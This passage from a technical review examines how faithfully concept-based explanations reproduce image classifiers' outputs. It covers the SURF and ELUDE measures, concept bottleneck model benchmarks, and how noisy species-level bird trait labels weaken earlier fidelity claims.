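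Narrowing the range of inputs can also change the explanation. In one experiment, a simple linear classifier served as a surrogate for a neural network around a single point. Shrinking the area the surrogate covered raised its fidelity and changed the weight of one of the two input features from positive to negative. A fidelity score therefore means little unless we also know how complex the surrogate is and which inputs it covers.

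Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, examine how researchers have made these choices for methods that discover concepts. Such methods typically show the user a set of concepts and a number for how important each one is to each class. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate for testing these explanations should meet three requirements:

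- **It should be as simple as possible.** The surrogate stands for the reasoning a person would do to get from the explanation to the network's output. If that step needs another neural network, the explanation hasn't made the output much easier to understand.
- **It should use everything in the explanation.** If the surrogate ignores the importance numbers, they can be completely wrong without lowering the score.
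- **The comparison should cover all of the network's outputs.** A surrogate may get the top class right and everything else wrong.

Yeh and colleagues' completeness score fails all three. It uses a trained network to rebuild the activations, ignores the importance of each concept, and checks only the correct class.

Kumar and Ahuja also reject the popular alternative of deleting concepts in order of importance and seeing how quickly the network's accuracy falls. It is unclear how to delete a concept, since setting its value to zero may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. The altered activations may also be unlike anything the network has processed, in which case we can learn little from them about how it normally behaves.

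Researchers still use deletion. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, removes concepts in order of their effect on the correct class. Most models lose accuracy sharply after a few deletions, and *CBM-Bench* concludes that bottleneck models with unsupervised concepts are "largely output-complete". But a sharp fall mainly shows that the model relies on a few concepts. A model that relied equally on a hundred concepts would lose accuracy slowly, even if they alone determined its output.

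Kumar and Ahuja's own measure is called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. Its surrogate needs no training. It scores a class by multiplying each concept's value by its importance for that class and adding up the results. A network's final layer computes its class scores in the same way, apart from a constant, so a surrogate of this form can in principle match it exactly.

SURF measures the average absolute difference between the surrogate's scores and the network's across all classes. It also converts the scores into probabilities and measures what fraction of the probability the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Raw scores are hard to interpret because their scale differs between networks, while the probabilities depend mostly on the top few classes.

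One test of SURF starts with an explanation that must be perfect because it uses the weights of the network's final layer as the concepts and importances. The test then makes the importances random, and finally the concepts too. A good measure should give worse scores at each step. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 to 0.883. A measure from ICE, another concept method, still gave a perfect score with random importances because it doesn't use the importances.

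Kumar and Ahuja's version of Yeh and colleagues' measure did worse. Its surrogate matched the network's top class on only 9% of images with the perfect explanation, but on 98% with the completely random one. The completeness score is defined using the best possible r, which would give the perfect explanation the highest score, so the definition can't account for this result. The cause is probably how Kumar and Ahuja adapted and trained the small network. Still, the result shows that a measure that requires training can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

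The check also showed a weakness of ordinary fidelity. With the right concepts and random importances, SURF's surrogate matched the network's top class on 97.5% of images, even though its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja then retested seven existing methods, with five concepts per class. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object.

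| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class | Probability error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition of the activations | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | directions that maximise the completeness score | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | repeated factorisation into non-negative parts | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | a single factorisation into non-negative parts | 98.9% | 0.628 |
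| MCD | groups of directions instead of single ones | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | the same, starting from segments of images | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | rebuilding activations from a few active units | 99.2% | 0.195 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. Even the best, the sparse autoencoder, on average assigned almost a fifth of the probability to different classes than the network did. Results were broadly similar on two other image classifiers, where no method matched the classifier's top class on more than 94% of images.

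By this report's definition of fidelity, however, five of the seven methods in the table score above 90%. Several of them might be good enough for someone who only wants to know which class the network will choose. Part of the probability error could also come from scale, since halving all of a surrogate's class scores would change its probabilities but not its top class. Scale can't explain all of the error, though, because the surrogates also ranked the classes quite differently from the network, with a rank correlation of 0.37 at best, where 1 would be a perfect match.

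Some methods were at a disadvantage. CRAFT and ICE produce scores that show which concepts matter most, but SURF treats these scores as exact weights. ConceptSHAP finds one set of concepts for all classes, and Kumar and Ahuja kept only the top five of 100 for each class. They expect ConceptSHAP would do better with more concepts.

They offer two explanations for the poor results. Most methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, so the concepts for "piano" may behave unpredictably on a photograph of a crab. Most methods also don't aim to reproduce the network's class scores. Some can do so only by adding a remainder for whatever the concepts missed, and this remainder has no meaning they could show a user.

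Finding more concepts often didn't help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and their gains levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the point where the gains level off to decide how many concepts to show, since earlier researchers had picked numbers such as 10 or 25 arbitrarily. SURF currently works only at a network's final layer, because earlier layers aren't linearly related to the output and a simple weighted sum isn't a suitable surrogate there.

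## How much of an image classifier do labelled concepts explain?

CME's surrogates used concept values predicted by probes, so probe errors may have caused some of the mismatches with the birds network. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using the true concept labels in their study of several image classifiers. Their method, *ELUDE* (Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled Decomposition), measures how many of a network's outputs a simple model can reproduce from the labels, and then how much extra information the model needs to reproduce the rest.

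### Fitting the labels first

ELUDE requires a trained network and a set of images with yes-or-no concept labels. It has two stages:

1. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from the labels. For each class, the model adds up the weights of the concepts present in the image, and it predicts the class with the highest total. A penalty on large weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, so only some of the concepts remain in use.
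2. Freeze those weights. Then fit a second linear model, which reads the activations just before the network's final layer, so that the two models' combined scores match the network's output as often as possible.

The combined scores are

W c(x) + V U a(x)

where c(x) is the list of true concept labels and a(x) the activations. W holds the frozen weights from the first stage. U condenses the activations into a small number of unlabelled features, and V weights those features for each class.

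The order matters because the network computes its class scores as a weighted sum of the same activations. If a researcher fitted both parts at once, the second part could copy the network's final layer and match every output, and the labels would contribute nothing. Fitting the labels first attributes to them everything they can reproduce, which can overstate how much the network relies on them. If a network recognises kitchens by a texture that always appears alongside ovens, ELUDE will count those outputs as explained by "oven".

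The number of unlabelled features has to be small, or the second part could be as hard to understand as the network itself. To choose that number, Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate how many features they would need without any labels, subtract the number of concepts still in use, and round the result to a nearby power of two.

They use "percentage of the model explained" to mean fidelity. The first stage limits q to a sparse linear model, so the ceiling for the true labels may be higher.

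### Scenes at three levels of detail

The first network was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, trained on the Places365 dataset to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined its outputs at three levels of detail: indoor or outdoor, 16 broad categories such as "workplace", and all 365 scenes. The labelled images came from a different dataset, ADE20K, which has labels for the objects and parts in each image. For the first two levels, they used the 112 objects and parts that appeared in at least 150 of the images used for fitting.

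Switching to a different collection of images limits how well any explanation can do. To estimate this limit, they trained a linear classifier on the network's own activations to predict its outputs on the ADE20K images. More images would probably raise the result, so it is a reference point rather than the upper bound they call it.

| Task | Labels alone | With unlabelled features | Upper bound |
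| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% (6 concepts) | – | 97.7% |
| 16 categories | 46.2% (29 concepts) | over 75% (8 features) | 78.0% |

The indoor–outdoor explanation is simple enough to apply by hand. Sky (2.14), tree (1.44) and building (0.87) count towards "outdoor", while floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) count towards "indoor". A photograph with sky, a tree and a wall scores 2.14 + 1.44 − 1.32 = 2.26, before adding the model's constant term, so the explanation would normally predict "outdoor".

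With 16 categories, the labels reach only 59% of the upper bound, compared with 98% for indoor or outdoor. The results also vary widely between categories. The labels reproduced 99% of the network's "home or hotel" outputs and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but none of those for seven of the 16 categories. If the network had chosen every category equally often, the overall figure would have been about 21%. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that one cause is the imbalance in ADE20K, which has more images of homes and hotels than of most other categories. For indoor sports and leisure, the only concept with any weight was sky, which counts against the category.

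The penalty on large weights accounts for some of the shortfall, since it removed 83 of the 112 concepts. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues set the penalty near the point where keeping more concepts stopped helping much, so a model with more concepts would probably have done only a little better.

For the 365 scenes, they used a longer list of 660 objects and parts. The network predicted 121 scenes more than 25 times each, but the labels-only model never predicted 46 of those, including hotel exteriors and arcades. The labels-only model reproduced more than 80% of the network's outputs for only eight scenes, including bedroom, kitchen, highway and skyscraper. Adding 32 unlabelled features raised the share reproduced across all scenes above 65%, and adding 64 raised it above 70%.

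The explained share fell as the task became finer, partly because the best constant guess matches at least half of the outputs when there are two classes but may match very few when there are 365. But the share also fell relative to the upper bound, which suggests that the labels miss more of what the network uses for finer distinctions. Sky and floor help a lot in separating indoor from outdoor scenes, whereas a hotel and an office block may contain similar labelled objects.

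### The birds again

Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied ELUDE to two bird classifiers, an ordinary ResNet-18 and one of Koh and colleagues' jointly trained concept bottleneck models. Labels for 112 attributes reproduced 26.6% of the ordinary network's outputs and 29.4% of the bottleneck model's. Adding eight unlabelled features raised the bottleneck model's figure above 80%, while the ordinary network needed 32 to reach the same level.

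The 29.4% is surprising because the bottleneck model computes the species only from its 112 concept scores. Its unlabelled features are weighted sums of those scores, so whatever the labels missed was already in the concept layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues think that the exact values of the scores matter, beyond whether each concept is present, and that the units may hold other information. On average, only two of the ten most important concepts for each species in their explanation were also in the top ten according to the bottleneck model's own weights.

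The labels themselves are probably responsible for much of the shortfall. In Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, the best classifier given only the labels recorded for each individual photograph named the right species 37.5% of the time. A network that usually names the right species will be hard to imitate from labels like these, whatever it relies on. (CME's much higher figure of 74.4% probably owes a lot to its different kind of concept label.)

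The gap between 26.6% and 29.4% is also small enough to arise easily by chance in a test on roughly 1,160 photographs, so it is weak evidence that the bottleneck model relies more on the attributes than the ordinary network does.

### A small remainder can still be a mystery

There were far fewer unlabelled features than activations in every experiment. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard this as progress, since eight features are easier to study than several hundred activations.

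For the 16 scene categories, though, part of this result is mathematically guaranteed, because a linear model that computes 16 scores never needs more than 16 features, however many activations it takes as input. Using eight features therefore at best halves the number needed. The reduction is more impressive for 200 bird species or 365 scenes.

A low count also doesn't mean that each feature is simple. In any network that chooses between two classes using a linear final layer, a single feature, the difference between the two class scores, reproduces all of the network's outputs without any concept labels. The remainder then has only one feature, but it contains everything the network does. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against using their method to claim that a model or a list of attributes is interpretable enough because the unlabelled part has few dimensions.

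The unlabelled part may also contain labelled concepts. Nothing in the second stage prevents a feature from carrying one of the 83 concepts that the penalty removed, or from correcting the weight of a concept that the first stage kept. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this indirectly with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output. The network's heat maps overlapped with the labelled objects by 8.8% on average, and those for the unlabelled part by 6.5%. So the unlabelled part seems to depend only modestly less on the labelled objects than the network does.

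The features fitted to the 16 categories also helped to reproduce the network's finer choices within those categories. They did better than random features but worse than features fitted to each finer task. Some seemed to respond to things people could name, such as castle-like buildings, but finding and checking such names is a separate problem.

### Dividing up the weights

An earlier method split the network's weights instead of its outputs. Zhou, Sun and Bau presented it in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018). The final layer of an image classifier has a list of weights for each class, which we can treat as a direction in the space of activations. Zhou and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to detect each of 660 objects and parts, which gave them a direction for each concept. They then wrote each class direction as

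w = s<sub>1</sub>q<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub>q<sub>n</sub> + r

where the q's are concept directions, the s's are positive weights and r is the remainder. The method adds one concept at a time, always choosing the one that shrinks the remainder most. It allows only positive weights because Zhou and colleagues consider "has a bed" easier to understand than "has no sky". ELUDE allows negative weights, which is how "sky" can count against an indoor scene.

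For a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the remainder averaged 65.9%. Ramaswamy and colleagues mistakenly cite this number as the share explained. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the 660 concepts, but that depends on how we read the percentage. If it is a ratio of lengths, then by Pythagoras's theorem the concept part of a typical class direction is about 75% as long as the whole, and so longer than the remainder. Neither reading gives the fidelity, because the remainder's length doesn't determine how often it changes which class wins.

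Workers on Mechanical Turk compared the concept-based explanations with three alternatives, two of which were plain heat maps. On average, the workers found the concept-based explanations more reasonable for all four networks tested, even though the concepts left a large remainder unexplained. An explanation can therefore convince people while leaving out a good deal.

Zhou and colleagues add that even an unlimited dictionary might leave a remainder, since a network may use visual features that match no natural human concept.

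### Dividing up the inputs

A third approach explains some inputs entirely and others not at all. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called "route, interpret, repeat". It starts with probes that predict concept values from a trained network's activations. A selector uses these values to send each input either to an "expert", which predicts the class using logical rules about the concepts, or to a residual network. Each later round trains a new selector and expert to explain the residual network from the previous round.

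Different experts can use different rules for the same class. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rules include a solid belly pattern, another's a multicoloured back and a third's grey legs. The selectors also use only concept values, so the experts and selectors together still form a single concept surrogate for the inputs they handle. Splitting up the inputs makes the rules more specific without giving the surrogate any extra information.

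Ghosh and colleagues tested seven combinations of network and dataset, covering birds, other animals, skin lesions and chest x-rays. The experts handled 90% to 98% of the test inputs. For birds, they handled 90% with a ResNet-101 and 95% with a vision transformer.

These figures partly reflect the design of the procedure, which keeps adding experts until they cover at least 90% of the inputs or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. Coverage counts every input that an expert handled, even if the expert's answer differed from the network's. For the ResNet-101 on birds, the experts and the residual network together were right on 84% of all inputs, about four percentage points below the original network's 88%. The experts alone were right on 86% of the inputs they took, but comparing that with 88% understates the loss, because they had left the hardest inputs to the residual network,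 and the original network also did badly on those.

In another experiment, the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds and had learned to rely on the background. It recognised 96% of waterbirds over water but only 67% over land. Ghosh and colleagues had included background concepts in the list, and the rule for one misclassified waterbird contained "forest". They then fine-tuned the network with layers designed to remove background information and trained new experts to imitate it. The new experts recognised waterbirds about equally well in both settings. Their rules include no background concepts, but this was almost guaranteed because the procedure discards any concept that the probes can't predict with at least 70% accuracy, and the background concepts now fell below that threshold.

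### How far concept-only models trail in 2026

Recent work mostly builds classifiers from concepts on top of a frozen pretrained network. To measure how much accuracy is lost by using concepts, researchers compare such a classifier with an unrestricted linear one trained on the same activations. The concepts usually come from a language model or a discovery algorithm, and a model trained on images and text often scores how well each concept fits an image.

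The smallest accuracy gaps between concept-only and unrestricted classifiers are now under half a percentage point. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) describes a model that rebuilds each image's activations from a few concepts, discards whatever those concepts don't capture, and classifies the reconstruction. Over 11 datasets, the model averaged 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for the unrestricted classifier. It was slightly ahead on ImageNet and the birds, and furthest behind on skin tumours, by 1.8 points. LaBo, an earlier concept-only model, averaged 85.7%.

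Other studies find larger gaps. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared several pretrained networks, and *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of concept-only model built on the same network.

| Pretrained network and task | Source | Concepts only | Unrestricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 11 datasets | Gong and colleagues | 87.0% | 87.4% |
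| Perception Encoder, 100 ImageNet classes | Tapli and colleagues | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | Tapli and colleagues | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-50, 365 scenes | Tapli and colleagues | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 1,000 ImageNet classes | Zhang and colleagues | 69.8–75.5% | 79.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, birds | Zhang and colleagues | 75.1–77.7% | 81.4% |

The gap depends on the pretrained network, the task and the source of the concept scores. For the ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, replacing the model that supplied the scores cut the gap from nearly six points to just over one. The gap is largest for the 365 scenes, which fits ELUDE's finding that object lists do worst on fine distinctions between scenes.

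These accuracies are measured against the true labels, so they don't measure fidelity to the original classifier. A small gap may also have little to do with the concepts, as Schmalwasser and colleagues showed with random mixtures of activations. In many concept-only models, each concept score is a weighted sum of the activations and each class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Each class score is therefore also a weighted sum of the activations, as in the unrestricted classifier. For ImageNet, two of Zhang and colleagues' models use 4,589 concepts to describe an image that the network represents with 512 numbers, so the concept layer could in principle preserve all the information. When Tapli and colleagues used random strings of letters as concepts, linear models still got over 85% on the 100 ImageNet classes. After they added a non-linear step before the concept scores, irrelevant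 concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also found a starker case with synthetic shapes, where one concept-only model, trained on concept labels from an automatic object detector, solved the task almost perfectly. But when they applied the correct rule for the task to the model's predicted concepts, the rule gave the right answer only 4% of the time, barely better than chance. The final classifier had learned to use scores that didn't measure the concepts they were named after.

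Some researchers now try to use fewer concepts. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly selects, from a large pool of discovered concepts, the one that best accounts for the remaining differences between its outputs and an unrestricted classifier's. The paper reports accuracy close to or above the unrestricted classifier's, with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier models that needed no concept labels. People or software name the concepts only after they are all selected.

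Concept-only models can also fall further behind when the images are damaged. Zhang and colleagues added noise, blur, fog and other damage to the test photographs. At a medium level of damage, the gap grew from 4–6 points to 8–24 on the birds but barely changed on ImageNet.

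## What does a poor fit show about missing concepts?

In the bird studies, CME's surrogate gave a different answer from its network on about a quarter of the photographs, and ELUDE's labels-only model did so on almost three quarters. The networks may rely on something missing from the list of 112 traits, but problems with the probes, the labels, the concept-to-output function q or the data can also lower fidelity, even when no concept is missing.

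| Possible cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The concept set lacks information the network uses | Calculate the highest possible fidelity from true concept values | The ceiling is low |
| Probes misread the concepts | Train separate concept predictors and refit q to their values | Fidelity rises |
| Labels are noisy, or describe the class instead of the input | Have several people label a sample of individual inputs | The new labels often differ from the old ones |
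| q is too simple | Fit a more flexible q to the same concept values | Fidelity on new inputs rises |
| The data are too few, or unlike the network's training data | Fit a classifier to the network's own activations on the same inputs | This classifier also fits badly |

The checks depend on one another. A ceiling calculated from unreliable labels, for example, may be low only because of the labels.

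### One missing concept can ruin the fit

In the coin-flip model described earlier, a single missing concept lowers the completeness score to zero. Yeh and colleagues represent the coin flips as m independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output as their exclusive-or, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1.

Suppose the concept set contains every bit except the last, and let s be the exclusive-or of the known bits. The network outputs s if the missing bit is 0 and the opposite of s if it is 1. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the known bits are, so no q can match the network more than half the time. With ten bits, the completeness score is 0 whether nine bits are known or none.

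The score also depends on how much the missing bits vary. If one bit is missing but is 0 in 90% of inputs, q can use 0 in its place and match the network 90% of the time, which gives a completeness score of 0.8. If two such bits are missing, using 0 for both matches the network when the bits are equal, which is 82% of the time, and the score is 0.64. But a single missing bit that is 0 in 82% of inputs also gives 0.64, so we can't infer from the score how many concepts are missing.

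For the same reason, a network may use a concept even if adding it to the list didn't improve the fit. When all ten bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, adding a bit improves the fit only if the other nine are already on the list.

### A surrogate can fail with nothing missing

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use exclusive-or to illustrate a different problem. There are two yes-or-no concepts, c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>, and the right output is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. Both concepts are in the set, so nothing is missing. But suppose q is linear, so that it answers "yes" when w<sub>1</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + b is above zero. To be right on all four combinations, it would need

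b < 0,  w<sub>1</sub> + b > 0,  w<sub>2</sub> + b > 0,  w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b > 0, and adding the other two gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so a linear q gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, its fidelity is at most 75%. Logistic regression does worse, because its best-fitting weights are all zero and it gives every combination a probability of 0.5.

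A two-level decision tree solves the problem exactly. The ceiling formula also gives 100%, because it places no restriction on the form of q. If the ceiling is high and the fitted surrogate's fidelity is low, the concept set is probably not the cause of the poor fit.

Debot and Marra observed the same problem in trained models. Their models had a side channel, which they could switch off to measure accuracy from the concepts alone. One task was to add two handwritten digits. The concepts were the digits themselves, so they determined the answer. Models with a neural network as q could reach high accuracy without relying on the side channel. Models with a linear q were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Another model used learned logic rules, which can in principle express addition, but it failed too. After Debot and Marra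 changed how it learned its rules, it solved the task almost perfectly using only the concepts. Even if a q can represent the right function, training may not find it, so it is worth trying several kinds of q.

For the birds, the form of q doesn't seem to matter much. Saralajew and colleagues used a linear model, a neural network and a large set of decision trees to predict the species from the trait labels of individual photographs. The more flexible models did only slightly better than the linear one.

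Another control is to replace the concepts with irrelevant ones. Tapli and colleagues recommend this as standard practice for concept bottleneck models, after finding that some models were about as accurate with terms from Roman law as with relevant concepts. If irrelevant concepts fit as well as the original ones, we can learn little about the concept set from either a high or a low score.

### Probe errors matter only for concepts the network uses

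Probes often predict concepts less accurately than models trained for the purpose, as Koh and colleagues found on the birds. But a high probe error doesn't necessarily lower fidelity. In the test with simple shapes, CME's probes predicted an object's position poorly, but the surrogate still matched the network perfectly because the network's output depended only on shape.

A good way to check whether the probes caused the poor fit is to fit q to the network's outputs using concept values from the more accurate predictor. If fidelity rises, probe errors were at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, the network may have discarded the concepts that the probes misread, in which case something else caused the poor fit. This check is better than comparing average concept errors because nobody knows in advance which traits a bird network uses.

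Kazhdan and colleagues nearly ran this check with their bottleneck model, which predicted the traits better than CME's probes and agreed with the birds network slightly more often. However, its q had learned to predict the true species, so we can't tell from the comparison how well a surrogate would do with the better concept values.

### Labels that describe the species

All of these checks are harder to interpret when the labels are wrong. The bird labels come from a majority vote within each species, so they describe the species and can be wrong for an individual photograph. Koh and colleagues call this approximation "mostly true" for the dataset, with some exceptions.

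The exceptions are common. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels agreed with the original labels for each photograph on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A typical photograph therefore has conflicting labels for about 20 of the 112 traits. In roughly 13 of these cases, the worker marked a trait that the species labels list as absent, and in the other seven, the worker did not mark a trait that they list as present.

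Some of the conflict comes from workers' mistakes. But when Saralajew and colleagues kept only the roughly 55% of labels that workers had marked as certain, agreement rose to just 84%, so uncertain answers explain little of the mismatch.

Later researchers have mostly kept the vote. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) keeps it because the original labels are so noisy and the vote improves overall performance, but warns that it can make models less fair. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) avoids part of the problem in an experiment where people had to tell two kinds of sparrow apart, by using only photographs that clearly show all the relevant body parts.

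Species labels also change what a concept predictor learns. A predictor that described each photograph exactly as the workers did would agree with the species labels only 82% of the time. To do much better, a predictor has to recognise the species and fill in traits it can't see. Saralajew and colleagues' bottleneck model, trained on species labels, matched 95% of them but only 81% of the labels for individual photographs.

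They also trained a model that computes each concept score from a single small patch of the photograph, so they could check which patch it used. With species labels, the patch that determined the score for a body trait was near the right body part only 18% of the time, compared with 46% with labels for individual photographs. With species labels, the patch was often on the head, which is especially useful for identifying the species. A probe for belly colour trained on species labels may likewise be detecting the species instead.

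The labels for individual photographs are an imperfect alternative. Suppose identifying a species takes five traits and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. All five labels are then right for only 59% of photographs (0.9<sup>5</sup>). Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the 37.5% accuracy of their best classifier as a rough reference point, not as the highest accuracy possible with these traits. An image model may also detect shades and degrees that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

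### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Researchers often fit a surrogate on different images from those the network was trained on, as in ELUDE's scene experiments. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the effect of this difference by fitting a linear classifier to the network's own activations on the new images. With 16 scene categories, this classifier matched the network on 78.0% of images, compared with 46.2% for a classifier that used the labelled objects.

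The difference of about 32 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the labels and the sparse q contributed to the poor fit. It is still only an estimate, because the two models may need different amounts of data.

This check can't show whether the classifier fits badly because there are too few images or because their content differs from that of the network's training data. Repeating it with the same number of images, but ones similar to the training data, would help. If the classifier still fits badly, there are probably too few images.

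### Does the argument about the birds network hold?

Kazhdan and colleagues concluded that their birds network relies on information outside the 112 traits, mainly because it was more accurate than a bottleneck model (82.7% against 75.7%). The species labels create problems for nearly every step of this argument.

Kazhdan and colleagues took the 96.4% accuracy achieved with true concept values as evidence that the concepts suffice. But according to Saralajew and colleagues, each species has its own combination of values, so a lookup table could identify every species perfectly. These unique combinations nearly guarantee high accuracy, so the 96.4% doesn't show whether someone could identify a bird from the traits visible in one photograph.

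With these labels, every photograph of a species has the same concept values, so the best q gives the network's most common output for that species. This q matches the network at least as often as the network is right. The highest possible fidelity is therefore at least 82.7%, which improves on the earlier bound of 79%. This figure mostly reflects the network's accuracy, since the same reasoning applies to any network with this accuracy, even one that looks only at the background.

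Missing concepts can't account for all of CME's poor fit, because its 74.4% is at least eight percentage points below the ceiling for the true species labels. That part of the shortfall must come from the probes, q or the data.

Koh and colleagues' results contradict the claim that 75.7% is an upper bound. Their jointly trained bottleneck model reached 80.1% accuracy, with a concept error of 3.1% compared with 3.4% for the sequential model that Kazhdan and colleagues used. This reduces the gap to the birds network from seven percentage points to less than three. Joint training may encourage a model to encode extra information about the species in its concept scores, which is a good reason not to treat 80.1% as the true limit either. But the sequential model also passes on real-valued scores, so its 75.7% isn't a clean measure of concept information.

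A more basic objection follows from how the labels work. Each species has its own combination of the 112 traits, so a surrogate can match the birds network on every photograph. Its p runs the network and looks up the traits of the species the network outputs, and its q looks up the species from those traits.

Its concept predictions would be good too. They would be perfect whenever the network identifies the species correctly, and wrong on some traits in the other 17.3% of photographs. If the species the network confuses differ by fewer than 22 traits on average, the overall concept error would be below the sequential model's 3.4%.

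This surrogate explains nothing, because it identifies the species first and then adds the traits. But it has the form q(p(x)), predicts the labels well, and is 82.7% accurate. So the accuracy gap between the network and one trained bottleneck model can't show that the network uses information beyond what these labels allow.

Supplying the true concept values improved the bottleneck model's accuracy, and Kazhdan and colleagues inferred from this that the necessary information can't be learned from the photographs. But correct values will help almost any model that makes mistakes, even when better training could have prevented the mistakes, and in this case the values also identify the species.

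Their conclusion may be partly right. If a photograph doesn't show a bird's belly, a model can only infer the belly's colour from other evidence about the species. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the difficulty of reading traits from single photographs, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

We also don't know how much agreement to expect. Two copies of the birds network, trained from different random starting points, would disagree on some photographs. If each were right 82.7% of the time, they could agree on anywhere from about 65% to 100% of them. Kazhdan and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so we can't tell whether the bottleneck model's 77.5% agreement is unusually low.

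The birds network that Kazhdan and colleagues studied may well use information outside the traits, but the fidelity scores don't show whether it does. Koh and colleagues' experiment with shuffled backgrounds gives better evidence that such networks can use other information, although its network had learned from birds pasted onto photographs of other places.

### Why the birds figures range from 27% to 74%

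CME and ELUDE both tried to use 112 traits to explain ordinary bird classifiers, but their fidelity scores differ by almost 48 percentage points. The experiments also differed in several other ways.

| | CME | ELUDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 |
| Concept values | predicted from the network's activations | true labels |
| Labels | the same for the whole species | probably separate for each photograph |
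| Form of q | decision tree or logistic regression | linear, with a penalty that removes concepts |
| Photographs used to fit q | up to 5,994, from the training set | about 3,500, from the test set |
| Fidelity | 74.4% | 26.6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues don't state which kind of label they used, so that entry is an inference. If they had used species labels, even a linear q should have identified most species, and so matched the network about as often as the network was right. A fidelity of 26.6% would then be very hard to explain.

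The kind of label is probably the most important difference. Saralajew and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of this by training the same models on species labels and on labels for individual photographs. Switching to the photograph labels lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2% for their joint bottleneck model and from 42.8% to 25.2% for the model limited to small patches.

Using predicted concept values probably also helped CME, even though we would normally expect true values to give a better fit. CME's probes take the network's own activations as input and were trained on species labels. When the network mistakes a crow for a raven, the probes may predict a raven's traits where the true labels describe a crow's, and q can then reproduce the mistake. Kazhdan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with their finding that CME's surrogate and the network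 gave the same wrong species for at least 3.6% of photographs.

Sparsity and the amount of data seem to matter less. ELUDE used about 17 photographs per species for fitting, with a penalty that removed concepts. Saralajew and colleagues used about 24 per species, and their best predictor reached 37.5%. If we treat the two results as comparable, these differences account for roughly 11 of the 48 percentage points, but the comparison is rough because Saralajew and colleagues predicted the true species, while ELUDE predicted a network's outputs.

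The photographs each q learned from may also have mattered. CME's q learned from the network's own training photographs. A network usually classifies nearly all of those correctly, so q probably had few of the network's mistakes to learn from and learned to name the true species. ELUDE's q learned from photographs that were new to the network, where its mistakes would have been more common.

To measure each effect, researchers would need to fit both kinds of surrogate to one network, using both kinds of label and the same photographs. Until they do, the difference between 27% and 74% is weak evidence about how much either network relies on the traits.

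### What a poor fit can establish

Suppose a surrogate has passed all the other checks: several people agree on the labels for individual inputs, a more flexible q does no better, and a classifier fitted to the network's activations matches the network's output well on the same data. Suppose also that no surrogate given only the recorded concept values can exceed 80% fidelity on inputs of this kind. Then for at least 20% of these inputs, the network's output differs from its most common output for the same concept values, so something other than those values must be affecting the output.

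The missing information could be a new concept, such as the background, but it could also be a finer version of a concept already on the list, such as the exact shade of a wing labeled "red", or a small detail of the photograph's cropping. Researchers can start by comparing pairs of inputs that have the same concept values but different outputs, and looking for what else differs.

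## Does a good fit show that the network uses the concepts?

If p may be any function, every network is concept-decomposable with respect to almost any list of concepts. Suppose a network distinguishes 200 bird species and the concept set contains eight yes-or-no traits. Eight traits have 256 possible combinations, so p can run the network, number the species it outputs, and encode that number in binary as the eight trait values. q can then be a lookup table that turns the trait values back into the species, which gives 100% fidelity. The surrogate would fit just as well if the eight concepts had nothing to do with birds.

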